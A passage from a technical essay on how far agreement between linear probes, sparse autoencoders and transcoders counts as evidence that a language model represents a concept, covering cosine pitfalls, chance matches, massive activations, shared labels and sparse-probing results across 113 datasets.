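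Agreement can also be lopsided. Two latents in different SAEs both responded most to words such as "mom" and "dad". Suvorikova and colleagues used a method that divides each latent's squared activation among its counterparts in the other SAE. It assigned 99% of the first latent's squared activation to the second, but that amount was only 55% of the second's total, so the second evidently covers much more.

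### Detecting a concept and writing it

Even for an ideal probe and an ideal SAE, the cosine can be low. Suppose an activation has only two entries. French adds the direction $(1, 0)$ and legal text adds $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the two are 37° apart:

$$x = f_{\text{French}}\,(1,\ 0) + f_{\text{legal}}\,(0.8,\ 0.6)$$

To detect French and ignore legal text, a readout has to be perpendicular to the legal direction. The readout $b = (0.6,\ -0.8)$ is perpendicular to it, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. So $b \cdot x = 0.6\, f_{\text{French}}$, and dividing by 0.6 gives the exact strength of French.

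| Text | Activation | Projection onto the French direction | $b \cdot x \,/\, 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French love letter | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| English contract | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| French contract | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1 |

Projecting onto the French direction itself works badly: the English contract scores almost as high as the love letter.

A perfect probe would therefore point along $b$. A perfect SAE would have a French latent with an encoder direction along $b$ and a decoder direction of $(1, 0)$. The probe and the latent classify every text the same way and respond with the same strength, but the cosine between the probe and the decoder direction is only 0.6. The legal direction has a cosine of 0.8 with that decoder direction, so someone looking for the vector closest to it would choose the legal direction over the perfect French probe.

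The two directions also give different results in an intervention. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the French contract's activation leaves $(0.8, 0.6)$, the activation of an English contract. A researcher who has only the probe might instead remove the activation's projection onto $b$. This also removes French, but it leaves $(1.44,\ 1.08)$, which contains 1.8 times as much of the legal direction as before.

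*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from a recording, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter, $(1, -1)$, subtracts the heartbeat, so it gives the second channel as much weight as the first even though the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue.

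In another of their examples, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on a channel that carries no information about the label as on the informative one, because this raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Any method that trains weights for accuracy will use such channels.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from a filter to its pattern. For a single filter $w$,

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\text{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

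where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. The numerator is the covariance of each entry of $x$ with the filter's output. In the French example, if French and legal text vary independently, this turns $b$ back into a vector along $(1, 0)$. If they vary equally but have a correlation of 0.5, the result points along $(1.4,\ 0.3)$, about 12° off towards legal text. The conversion therefore removes the tilt that the probe needed for detection, but it can't separate concepts that tend to occur together. Filters and patterns point the same way if the entries of $x$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, but entries are hardly ever uncorrelated in brain recordings, and there is little reason to expect it of a language model.

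Some probes come close to the pattern from the start. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a probe that uses the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative examples. If contracts are equally common in French and in other languages, this difference points along $(1, 0)$. Two standard probes trained on the same sentences for the same concept could have cosines of 1 and 0.6 with the same decoder direction.

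A latent's encoder and decoder directions are often close. Liu and Deng report that they are highly aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2, but standard SAE training does not require this. When they are far apart, even a probe identical to the encoder direction would have a low cosine similarity with the decoder direction, and a researcher might well report that the probe and the SAE disagree.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, compare a latent's encoder and decoder directions by their inner product instead of their cosine. In SAEs for several models, they found one group of latents with inner products near 1 and another with inner products near 0. In the French example, the encoder direction is $(1, -1.33)$ after the division by 0.6, so the inner product is 1 and the cosine of 0.6 does not indicate a defect. A latent with an inner product near 0 detects one thing and writes something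 almost unrelated. Brzozowski and Chung suspect that such latents are artifacts of training. A match between a probe and only one of such a latent's two directions would mean little.

A fair comparison therefore sets the probe against the encoder direction, or the probe's pattern against the decoder direction. One can also compare the probe with the whole dictionary, as *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) does for a classifier of blond hair in photographs. The inner product of the probe with each decoder direction shows how much that latent contributes to the probe's score. For the French probe, the inner product is 0.6 with the French latent and 0 with the legal-text latent. This is the best possible result, and better than 0.9 and 0.7 would be.

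### Close directions and their effects

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) measured how often latents with close directions in separately trained SAEs also have similar effects. Li used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn each patch of an image into a vector. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and paired their latents one to one to match their decoder directions as closely as possible. Li then removed a latent's contribution, separately removed its partner's, and compared the two changes in the encoder's final output on new images. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first latent.

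At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with SAEs half as wide. Of the 512 pairs at DINOv2's layer 6 whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, 208 still failed. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoders among the latents. Each latent had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its copy, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

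Much of this is predictable from what the latents add at the layer itself. The relative error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the ratio of the two latents' overall strengths. With equal strengths, the error is below a quarter only if $c\rho$ is above 0.875, so a pair with both values at 0.9 would fail. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 whatever the other two values are. Researchers who count a cosine of 0.7 as a match are being generous.

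Li tried this formula as a predictor after seeing the main results. It was wrong on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule that used only the two cosines. It still got one of those pairs wrong on a fresh set of images. That pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, so the later layers had magnified a small difference.

Predicting the effects of an intervention from a probe is even harder. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing that entry does not affect the output. Data collected without intervening cannot reveal this, because the two entries differ only after an intervention.

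Guo and colleagues tested the same thing in four language models, with linear probes that predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from a latent's direction. They then set single latents to zero. The probes predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 17–35% of cases, while the models' gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, did so in 91–97%. The probes' figures somewhat understate their accuracy, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and many of the latents never activated at the final token, the only one the probes used. Still, a researcher who relied on the probes would usually have been wrong about what the intervention did.

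One of their examples, chosen afterwards as an illustration, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

### Agreement by chance

A low cosine can hide real agreement, and a high one can arise by accident. A researcher with a probe usually searches the whole dictionary for its closest match, and the best of many random directions may look respectable. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from zero. The largest of $W$ such cosines is up to about

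$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln W}{d}}$$

For 131,072 latents in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives a best chance match of 0.08, so a best match of 0.3 would seem far beyond chance. Chance matches are much closer in small spaces. For the 64 latents and 64 dimensions of the TinyStories SAEs, the formula gives 0.36, and the average latent's closest counterpart in another SAE had a decoder cosine of 0.44.

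The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Vectors that follow this uneven spread tend to lie near the same few directions, and so near one another. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along the main axes, random vectors with this spread have cosines about as large as they would in an evenly filled space of

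$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

dimensions. If this number were 200 instead of 3,584, the best of 131,072 random matches could reach roughly 0.34, and the cosine of 0.3 would be nothing special. The right comparison is therefore with random directions that have the same covariance as the real ones.

Li ran a similar check for effects on the output by training SAEs on random data with the same covariance as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed. None of 9,600 passed when the second SAE's decoder directions were random, and none of 4,608 passed when Li swapped partners among the trained latents. Effects evidently match by chance much less often than directions do.

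### Choosing the latent with the labels that score it

A researcher who uses the same labelled examples to choose the best latent and to measure its performance is also likely to overestimate that performance. Suppose there are 100 French and 100 other sentences, and none of the 131,072 latents has anything to do with French. Each latent's AUC would still differ from 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best could reach about 0.70. This is an upper estimate, since most latents are inactive on most sentences, which keeps their AUC near 0.5. Probes can also overfit, but researchers normally test them on new examples, and a latent chosen from a huge dictionary needs the same test.

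The remedy is to choose latents on one set of examples and score them on another. Guo and colleagues chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. Suvorikova and colleagues used half of their documents to pick the latents that contributed most to a difference between topics, then estimated those contributions on the other half.

Separate examples prevent an inflated score but do not guarantee that the search found the best latent. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* uses a common method, which picks the latents whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative examples. Deng and colleagues ranked their French latents by a difference of this kind. Researchers who use the method acknowledge that latents are not all on the same scale, so it may favour large activations over reliable ones. A latent that averages 22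 on French and 20 on everything else would rank above one that is always 1 on French and 0 otherwise. The probe could then seem to disagree with the SAE even though the right latent was in the dictionary.

New examples from the same collection also do not remove an artifact found throughout it, such as the accents in the French sentences.

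## What the methods assume in common

Accented letters can fool a probe and an SAE together because the researcher uses the same sentences for both. The methods also have deeper things in common, which suggests a general argument that their agreement is not independent. It has four premises:

1. Probes, SAEs and transcoders all detect a concept by a linear function of an activation.
2. SAEs and transcoders also assume that only a few latents are active at once.
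3. Researchers usually apply the methods to the same model and to similar text.
4. The names of the concepts come from the same people or the same labelling models.

If one of these shared assumptions is false, every method that relies on it may go wrong at once.

But a shared assumption makes positive agreement weaker evidence only if the assumption is false and its failure leads the methods to the same false positive. Such shared errors raise $P(B \mid A, \neg H)$ above $P(B \mid \neg H)$. A false assumption could instead cause all the methods to find nothing, or produce a false positive in only one of them, in which case they would disagree.

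A comparison of the methods shows that the overlap is also incomplete. The comparison includes the k-sparse probe, a classifier trained on only $k$ selected latents.

| | Dense linear probe | k-sparse probe | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a concept by | a linear score | a linear score over $k$ latents | a linear score, then a cut-off | a linear score, then a cut-off |
| Assumes few active latents | no | yes, through its dictionary | yes | yes |
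| Training target | the label | the label | the activation itself | the MLP's output |
| Labels in training | yes | yes | no | no |
| Concept named | before training | before training | after training | after training |
| Usual training text | labelled examples | labelled examples, plus the dictionary's text | large unlabelled collection | large unlabelled collection |

The methods can disagree even when they share an assumption, mainly because their training targets differ. A probe can use any direction that helps it classify, even if the activations vary little along it. An SAE lowers its loss mainly by reconstructing directions along which the activations vary a lot, and a transcoder does the same for the MLP's output.

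### Linear readouts without learning

A probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, and so does each latent of an SAE or transcoder before its cut-off. The first premise is therefore nearly true. (TopK is a partial exception, since a latent's score also has to beat the scores of other latents.)

The trouble with linear readouts is that they can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why. Suppose someone passes pictures through $d$ random functions $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_d$ and wants to read off a quantity $s$, such as a person's position in the picture. If $s$ depends smoothly enough on the picture, it equals a weighted average over all the random functions that one could have drawn. The average over the $d$ functions actually drawn approximates it:

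$$s \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i\,\psi_i$$

The right-hand side is a linear readout with weights $\beta_i / d$. Its expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, where $K$ is the largest value that a random function can take and $R$ measures how complicated $s$ is. With enough random functions, the error becomes as small as one likes, even though the functions are untrained.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. An activation meets it if most of its variance is a linear function of the quantities of interest, or factors. One way to check is to run the probe backwards. Forward $R^2$ is the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe predicts from the activation. Reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activation's variance that a linear map predicts from the factors:

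$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - (Ws + \mu)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting matrix and constant, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The two can be very different. Take an activation with 200 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, two of which are the factors. A probe recovers the factors perfectly, so forward $R^2$ is 1, but reverse $R^2$ is only 2/200, or 0.01.

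Reverse $R^2$ is the first of three diagnostics. The second, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions along which the activations vary most are linear functions of the factors. The third, transfer, tests whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another. A linear world model does well on all three, but good results do not prove that a network is a linear world model.

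To test the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation with two known factors, the coordinates of a point in a square. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network, which they either left untrained or trained to output the coordinates. At a width of about 100, forward $R^2$ was close to 1 even for the untrained network. Reverse $R^2$ levelled off at about 0.2 for untrained networks but reached 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights. A network of the same size trained without the penalty also had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000, but its reverse $R^2$ was 0.78. The penalty probably raises reverse $R^2$ because it discourages the large weights needed to read a factor from a direction with little variance.

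Real image encoders fell in between. DINOv3 is an image encoder trained on unlabeled images. Kutluozen and colleagues gave it computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals and tried to recover the positions of the people and animals.

| Measure | DINOv3 | Same network, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 (0.66 with a better-tuned probe) |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
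| Correlation, same drawing style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, new drawing style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Twelve position factors could not account for all the variance of such an activation however well the encoder represented them, so a reverse $R^2$ of 0.18 is not as low as it sounds. In the scenes drawn in one of the two styles, no 12 factors could reach more than 0.61. DINOv3 reached about 35% of that limit and the untrained network about 5%. All six vision transformers tested on these scenes had a higher reverse $R^2$ than their untrained versions. Within the DINOv3 family, positions could be decoded better from the largest model than from the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), but they accounted for less of its variance (0.17 against 0.26).

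Results were less consistent on other datasets. On photographs of celebrities, trained encoders reached 28–36% of the limit, while untrained ones reached 7–11%. On two standard sets of simple images, training improved forward $R^2$ but lowered reverse $R^2$. Some of these comparisons also changed sign depending on how the researchers represented the factors as numbers.

I would not require a concept like French to pass the reverse test. A language model has to represent thousands of other things, so French should account for only a small share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues note that their two variance-based measures underrate factors on sparse or low-variance directions, and that an SAE detects such factors better. But their simulation shows that high probe accuracy can come from the richness of the activations alone.

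An SAE would probably make that error only rarely. The random readout adds up small contributions from many functions, and what it recovers may account for little of the variance. Training for low reconstruction error would seldom produce a latent for it, so a matching latent is some evidence against this explanation. The exception is anything that already dominates an untrained network's activations. For example, such a network still gives different words different activations, so a probe and an SAE could probably both find the word "le" in it.

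### Concepts that are not a single direction

Linearity can also fail because a concept needs more than one direction, as in the standard example of weekdays arranged in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months, and concluded that the circles represent time continuously.

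Later work still supports the circle, but its continuity is now in doubt. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved an activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

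None of the changes that Gupta and colleagues tried filled the gaps between days. Mentioning an hour in the sentence shifted a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not fully understand why some regions are insensitive to changes, and that weekdays are discrete. Continuous quantities such as colour or temperature might behave differently.

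Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on this circle, at a distance of 1 from the centre. A probe pointing at Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the others, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Wednesday. An SAE or transcoder latent with the same direction and threshold would do the same. All three methods would then agree, correctly, that Wednesday is linearly readable. But it would be wrong to conclude from their agreement that Wednesday has its own direction, independent of the other days. The methods share this false positive because each looks for one direction at a time.

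The methods can also miss the same things. Within the plane of the circle, no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. If the rest of the activation did not help, every linear readout would fail to separate the two groups, even though the plane contains all the information needed to do so.

An SAE can still represent a curve by using several latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of doing this. A small, fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the whole curve, or each latent can cover one piece of the curve. The SAEs they examined fell between the two, using many redundant latents that were only partly specialised. On artificial data with known curves, SAEs captured the curves best with about four active latents.

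Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why separately trained SAEs return different latents, since there are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces. If so, a probe that matches one latent matches a piece whose edges depend partly on the random seed. Looking at groups of latents helps. On the artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the known curves without labels by analysing which latents tend to activate together or exclude one another.

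### What sparsity lets an SAE find

A dense probe can put weight on every entry of an activation and requires no assumption about how many concepts are present. SAEs and transcoders are designed to be sparse, and different ways of enforcing sparsity favour different concepts.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked this out for three designs. An encoder first computes a list of linear scores, $v$. The next step replaces $v$ with the nearest point in some permitted set $S$:

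$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector with no negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU, which sets each score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, combines two such projections.

The choice of $S$ limits where in activation space a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, like a linear probe, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK latent fires where its score is among the $k$ highest, a region shaped like a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin, so it suits concepts that differ in angle. Because TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, it also suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

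Hindupur and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail by generating clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not the ones near it. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that fall on the concept's points with the share of those points on which it fires. A perfect detector scores 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a far cluster but never above 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

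In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE could explain 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. A single value of $k$ was therefore too small for some concepts or larger than others needed. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs mostly avoided this problem because they used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, a design that compares the distances from an activation to a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both the near and the far cluster. On activations from the image encoder DINOv2, it had the best single-latent detectors for ten classes of photographs, with perfect scores for four. They offer it as an example, not as the best design for every case, because it too assumes something about the concepts, namely that distance separates them. The concepts they tested were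 all mutually exclusive, but a text can be both French and legal, so the exact scores may not carry over to language models.

The failures in these tests are mostly misses. A ReLU SAE has no good latent for the near cluster, and a linear probe would fail too because no straight line separates that cluster from the rest of the data. Both methods would wrongly indicate that the concept is absent, so agreement between them on a negative result is rather weak evidence. A TopK SAE or SpaDE would be a better second check, since their regions have different shapes.

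For positive results, the sparsity assumption matters less when an SAE is compared with a dense probe. If an SAE merges French and legal text into one latent to reduce the number of active latents, a dense probe trained on a balanced set of examples can still separate them, because it has no sparsity constraint on latents. A transcoder might merge them too, because its encoder has the same form and its latents must also be sparse. A k-sparse probe can use only the latents the dictionary contains. The sparsity assumption therefore mainly weakens the evidence from agreement between an SAE and a transcoder, or between an SAE and a sparse probe trained on its latents.

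### A flaw in the activations themselves

The methods can reasonably use the same activations, since a claim about a layer needs evidence from that layer. But a property of the activations unrelated to the concept could distort the results of several methods, just as damage to a sample can appear under two different microscopes.

Massive activations are one such property. In many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous on a few tokens, and other tokens then attend heavily to those tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

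An SAE has to reconstruct this component, and TopK lets it do so in many ways. Suppose the component points along $(1, 0)$ and has strength $a$. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ would do. But two latents with directions $(c, s)$ and $(c, -s)$, both of length 1, work just as well:

$$\frac{a}{2c}\,(c,\ s) + \frac{a}{2c}\,(c,\ -s) = (a,\ 0)$$

The sideways parts of the two latents cancel at any angle. TopK limits how many latents are active but does not penalise large values, so it barely favours any one solution, and each seed leads to a different one. Removing one of the two latents leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which can make the model's predictions much worse.

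The latents that seem most important often don't reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match (a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is misleading for the same reason. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

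$$\text{unexplained share outside the component} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component, where most of what a researcher would call a concept presumably lies.

The ReLU design with an L1 penalty avoids the unstable ranking. The two-latent solution above needs activations totalling $a/c$, which is always more than the total of $a$ for a single aligned latent, so the single latent incurs a smaller penalty. Adding such a penalty to TopK raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents with a match in another run from 6% to 95%. Delisle and Tan also fixed the problem by removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The two Gemma 2 models they tested, whose first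 components were the least dominant, did not have the problem.

Massive activations can also distort supervised directions. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for negation separately in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, by subtracting the mean activation of positive sentences from that of negative ones. In Gemma-3-4B, the average cosine between the four directions was 0.96, but one of the 2,560 entries accounted for around 90% of each direction's squared length. With that entry set to zero, the average cosine fell to 0.64.

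If two directions each have 90% of their squared length in the same entry, with the same sign, and the remaining parts have a cosine of 0.64, the overall cosine is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.64$, or 0.96. Even if the remaining parts had a cosine of 0, the overall cosine would be 0.9. The large entry also made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues added the directions to activations to make translations negative, or subtracted them to make translations positive. Removing the large entry changed the success rate by 0.4 percentage points on average.

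Here a shared property can produce matching false positives. If a supervised direction and a decoder direction both have a large value in the same entry, their cosine will be high whatever else they represent. This problem affects cosines and importance rankings more than classification. Delisle and Tan found that removing the first component changed the average accuracy of classifiers trained on 20 selected latents by less than one percentage point in every model. Researchers can check for the problem by removing the dominant entry or component before comparing directions.

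Transcoders may run into the same trouble when they imitate the early MLPs that create massive activations, because they have to reproduce those activations. Transcoders for later MLPs might avoid it.

### Gaps in the text

Methods can go wrong when their training text leaves out certain combinations of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data contain the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A collection might similarly consist of French news reports and news reports about sport, but no French reports about sport. A text in this collection is French exactly when it is not about sport, so a probe for French can score well by detecting the absence of sport. It would then fail on a French football report.

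In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, which squeezed three concepts into two dimensions, linear probes for the first and third concepts fitted the training combinations well but failed badly on the combination missing from training. SAEs also failed to recover the concepts from that combination. In larger experiments of the same kind, the SAEs failed mainly because the decoder directions in their learned dictionaries were substantially wrong. Working out the active latents separately for each activation, without the SAE's encoder, did not help as long as the dictionary stayed the same. The researchers point out that a linear function may be unable to separate concepts even when an activation is a linear mixture of them, and in such cases a shortcut may be the best that a linear readout can do.

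A probe and an SAE can share this shortcut only if their training datasets have the same gap. That is plausible when a researcher trains a small SAE on the same narrow dataset as the probe. It is less likely when the SAE comes from a public release trained on a broad sample of the web, which surely contains French football reports. But some combinations are rare everywhere, and using separate datasets does not help with those.

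### Who names the concepts

Researchers often use the same labels to define a probe and to choose an SAE latent. Nguyen and colleagues used the same 150 pairs of English sentences, written by the model GPT-5.4-mini, to compute the English negation direction and to rank SAE latents by how much more active each was on the negative sentences than on the positive ones. Any quirk in how GPT-5.4-mini writes negative sentences could have affected both choices, so the fact that both methods found "negation" adds little evidence at this stage.

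Latents that share the label "negation latent" can also respond to different words. In Gemma-3-4B, the chosen latent responded mainly to negation words such as "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, it responded to other words in negated sentences, and in Qwen3.5-9B, it responded to both. A probe trained on the negated verb would therefore match the three latents to different degrees.

Naming latents from the examples that activate them most avoids using the probe's labels, but researchers often have language models do the naming, and these have biases of their own. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a procedure of this kind from text to images. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model reads the captions for patches that strongly activate a latent and suggests what they have in common. The same model or another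 then uses this suggestion to predict the latent's activations on further images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. If the captions omit texture, for instance, neither step can reveal that a latent responds to it.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with established measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error and sparsity. The measures correlated neither with the score nor with one another, so a latent can score well on one of them and still have the wrong name. The choice of labelling model matters too. When Delisle and Tan had a Qwen model name the top latents of Pythia-1.4B and a Mistral model test the names, the average AUC was 0.55, barely better than chance. When they reversed the roles, the average for the same latents was 0.67.

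Shared labels are probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because a researcher can get new ones. Nguyen and colleagues then tested the same direction and latent on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and on longer sentences from a translation benchmark. In Gemma-3-4B, adding or subtracting either one reversed the meaning of at least 86% of translations in every language. In the original four languages, random directions of the same length never made a sentence negative and made at most 6% positive. Human judges agreed with the automatic scoring on about 94% of the longer sentences. A quirk of GPT-5.4-mini's short English sentences is very unlikely to explain these results.

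## Sparse probing: how well SAE latents match labelled concepts

Negation is only one concept, so researchers use sparse probing to find out how often an SAE has latents for the concepts people label. They collect many labelled datasets and, for each one, train one classifier on the raw activations and another on a few of the SAE's latents, then compare their scores. This tests whether probes and SAEs agree across many concepts, but only about which examples belong to each concept.

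### The procedure

One task in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room".

They run every text through the model and record the activation of the last token at one layer. By then, attention has moved information from earlier tokens to the last one, so its activation can reflect the whole text. The SAE's encoder turns each activation into a long list of latents, nearly all of them zero. For each latent $i$, they compute

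$$\Delta_i = \big|\,\bar{z}_i^{\text{ with}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{ without}}\,\big|$$

where the first term is the latent's mean activation on the training texts with the phrase and the second is its mean on those without it. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference. Because of the absolute value, a latent that fires mainly on texts without the phrase can also qualify.

Finally, they fit a logistic regression to these $k$ latents, with an L1 penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. For comparison, they fit another to the whole raw activation, with a penalty on squared weights. They measure the AUC of both classifiers on held-out texts.

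With $k = 1$, a high score requires a single latent that separates the two classes, but with $k = 128$, the regression can score well by combining dozens of latents that each match the concept poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used $k = 16$ for probes that are easy to interpret and $k = 128$ for probes that perform well.

If an SAE's dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, a sparse probe only has to choose among a few candidates, so it should need fewer examples than a classifier that fits thousands of weights. Wrong labels should also do less harm, because a classifier with few latents has few ways to fit the errors. But an SAE loses some of the information in the activation, all of which is available to an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore looked for conditions hard enough for the sparse probe's advantages to outweigh the lost information.

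### Results on 113 datasets

Their 113 yes-or-no tasks range from recognising Python code to guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

Five methods were tried on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network. Each was tuned by choosing among ten settings. Logistic regression performed best most often.

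Someone who builds many sparse probes and reports the best test score will be impressed by luck. A practitioner has to choose a method before seeing the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues imitated that choice in a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the ordinary method with the best AUC on a separate validation set and recorded its AUC on the test set. Then they added the sparse probes to the list and picked again. The benefit of having sparse probes is

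$$\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of all methods}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best ordinary method})$$

where "best" refers to the validation score. The benefit can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.94 in validation and 0.93 on the test set, while a sparse probe has 0.95 and 0.91. Adding the sparse probe changes the choice and costs 0.02.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The results were no better under the harder conditions.

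| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver of arrows | no gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | quiver of arrows | no gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | one sparse probe against logistic regression | no gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | one sparse probe against logistic regression | worse |

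The last two rows use direct comparisons because validation scores would be misleading when the validation labels are also wrong or the validation texts do not resemble the test texts.

The procedure did choose sparse probes on up to 40 datasets in some conditions. With very few training examples, this was mostly because several methods had perfect validation scores and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the sparse probe. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, except that sparse probes did clearly better on a few tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the test with shifted data on that model.

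Sparse probes improved as either $k$ or L0 (the number of active latents) increased, but dictionary size hardly mattered. A less sparse SAE keeps more of the activation, so the improvement with L0 suggests that lost information is part of the problem. Newer SAE designs scored slightly higher across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

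### A latent that works only in English

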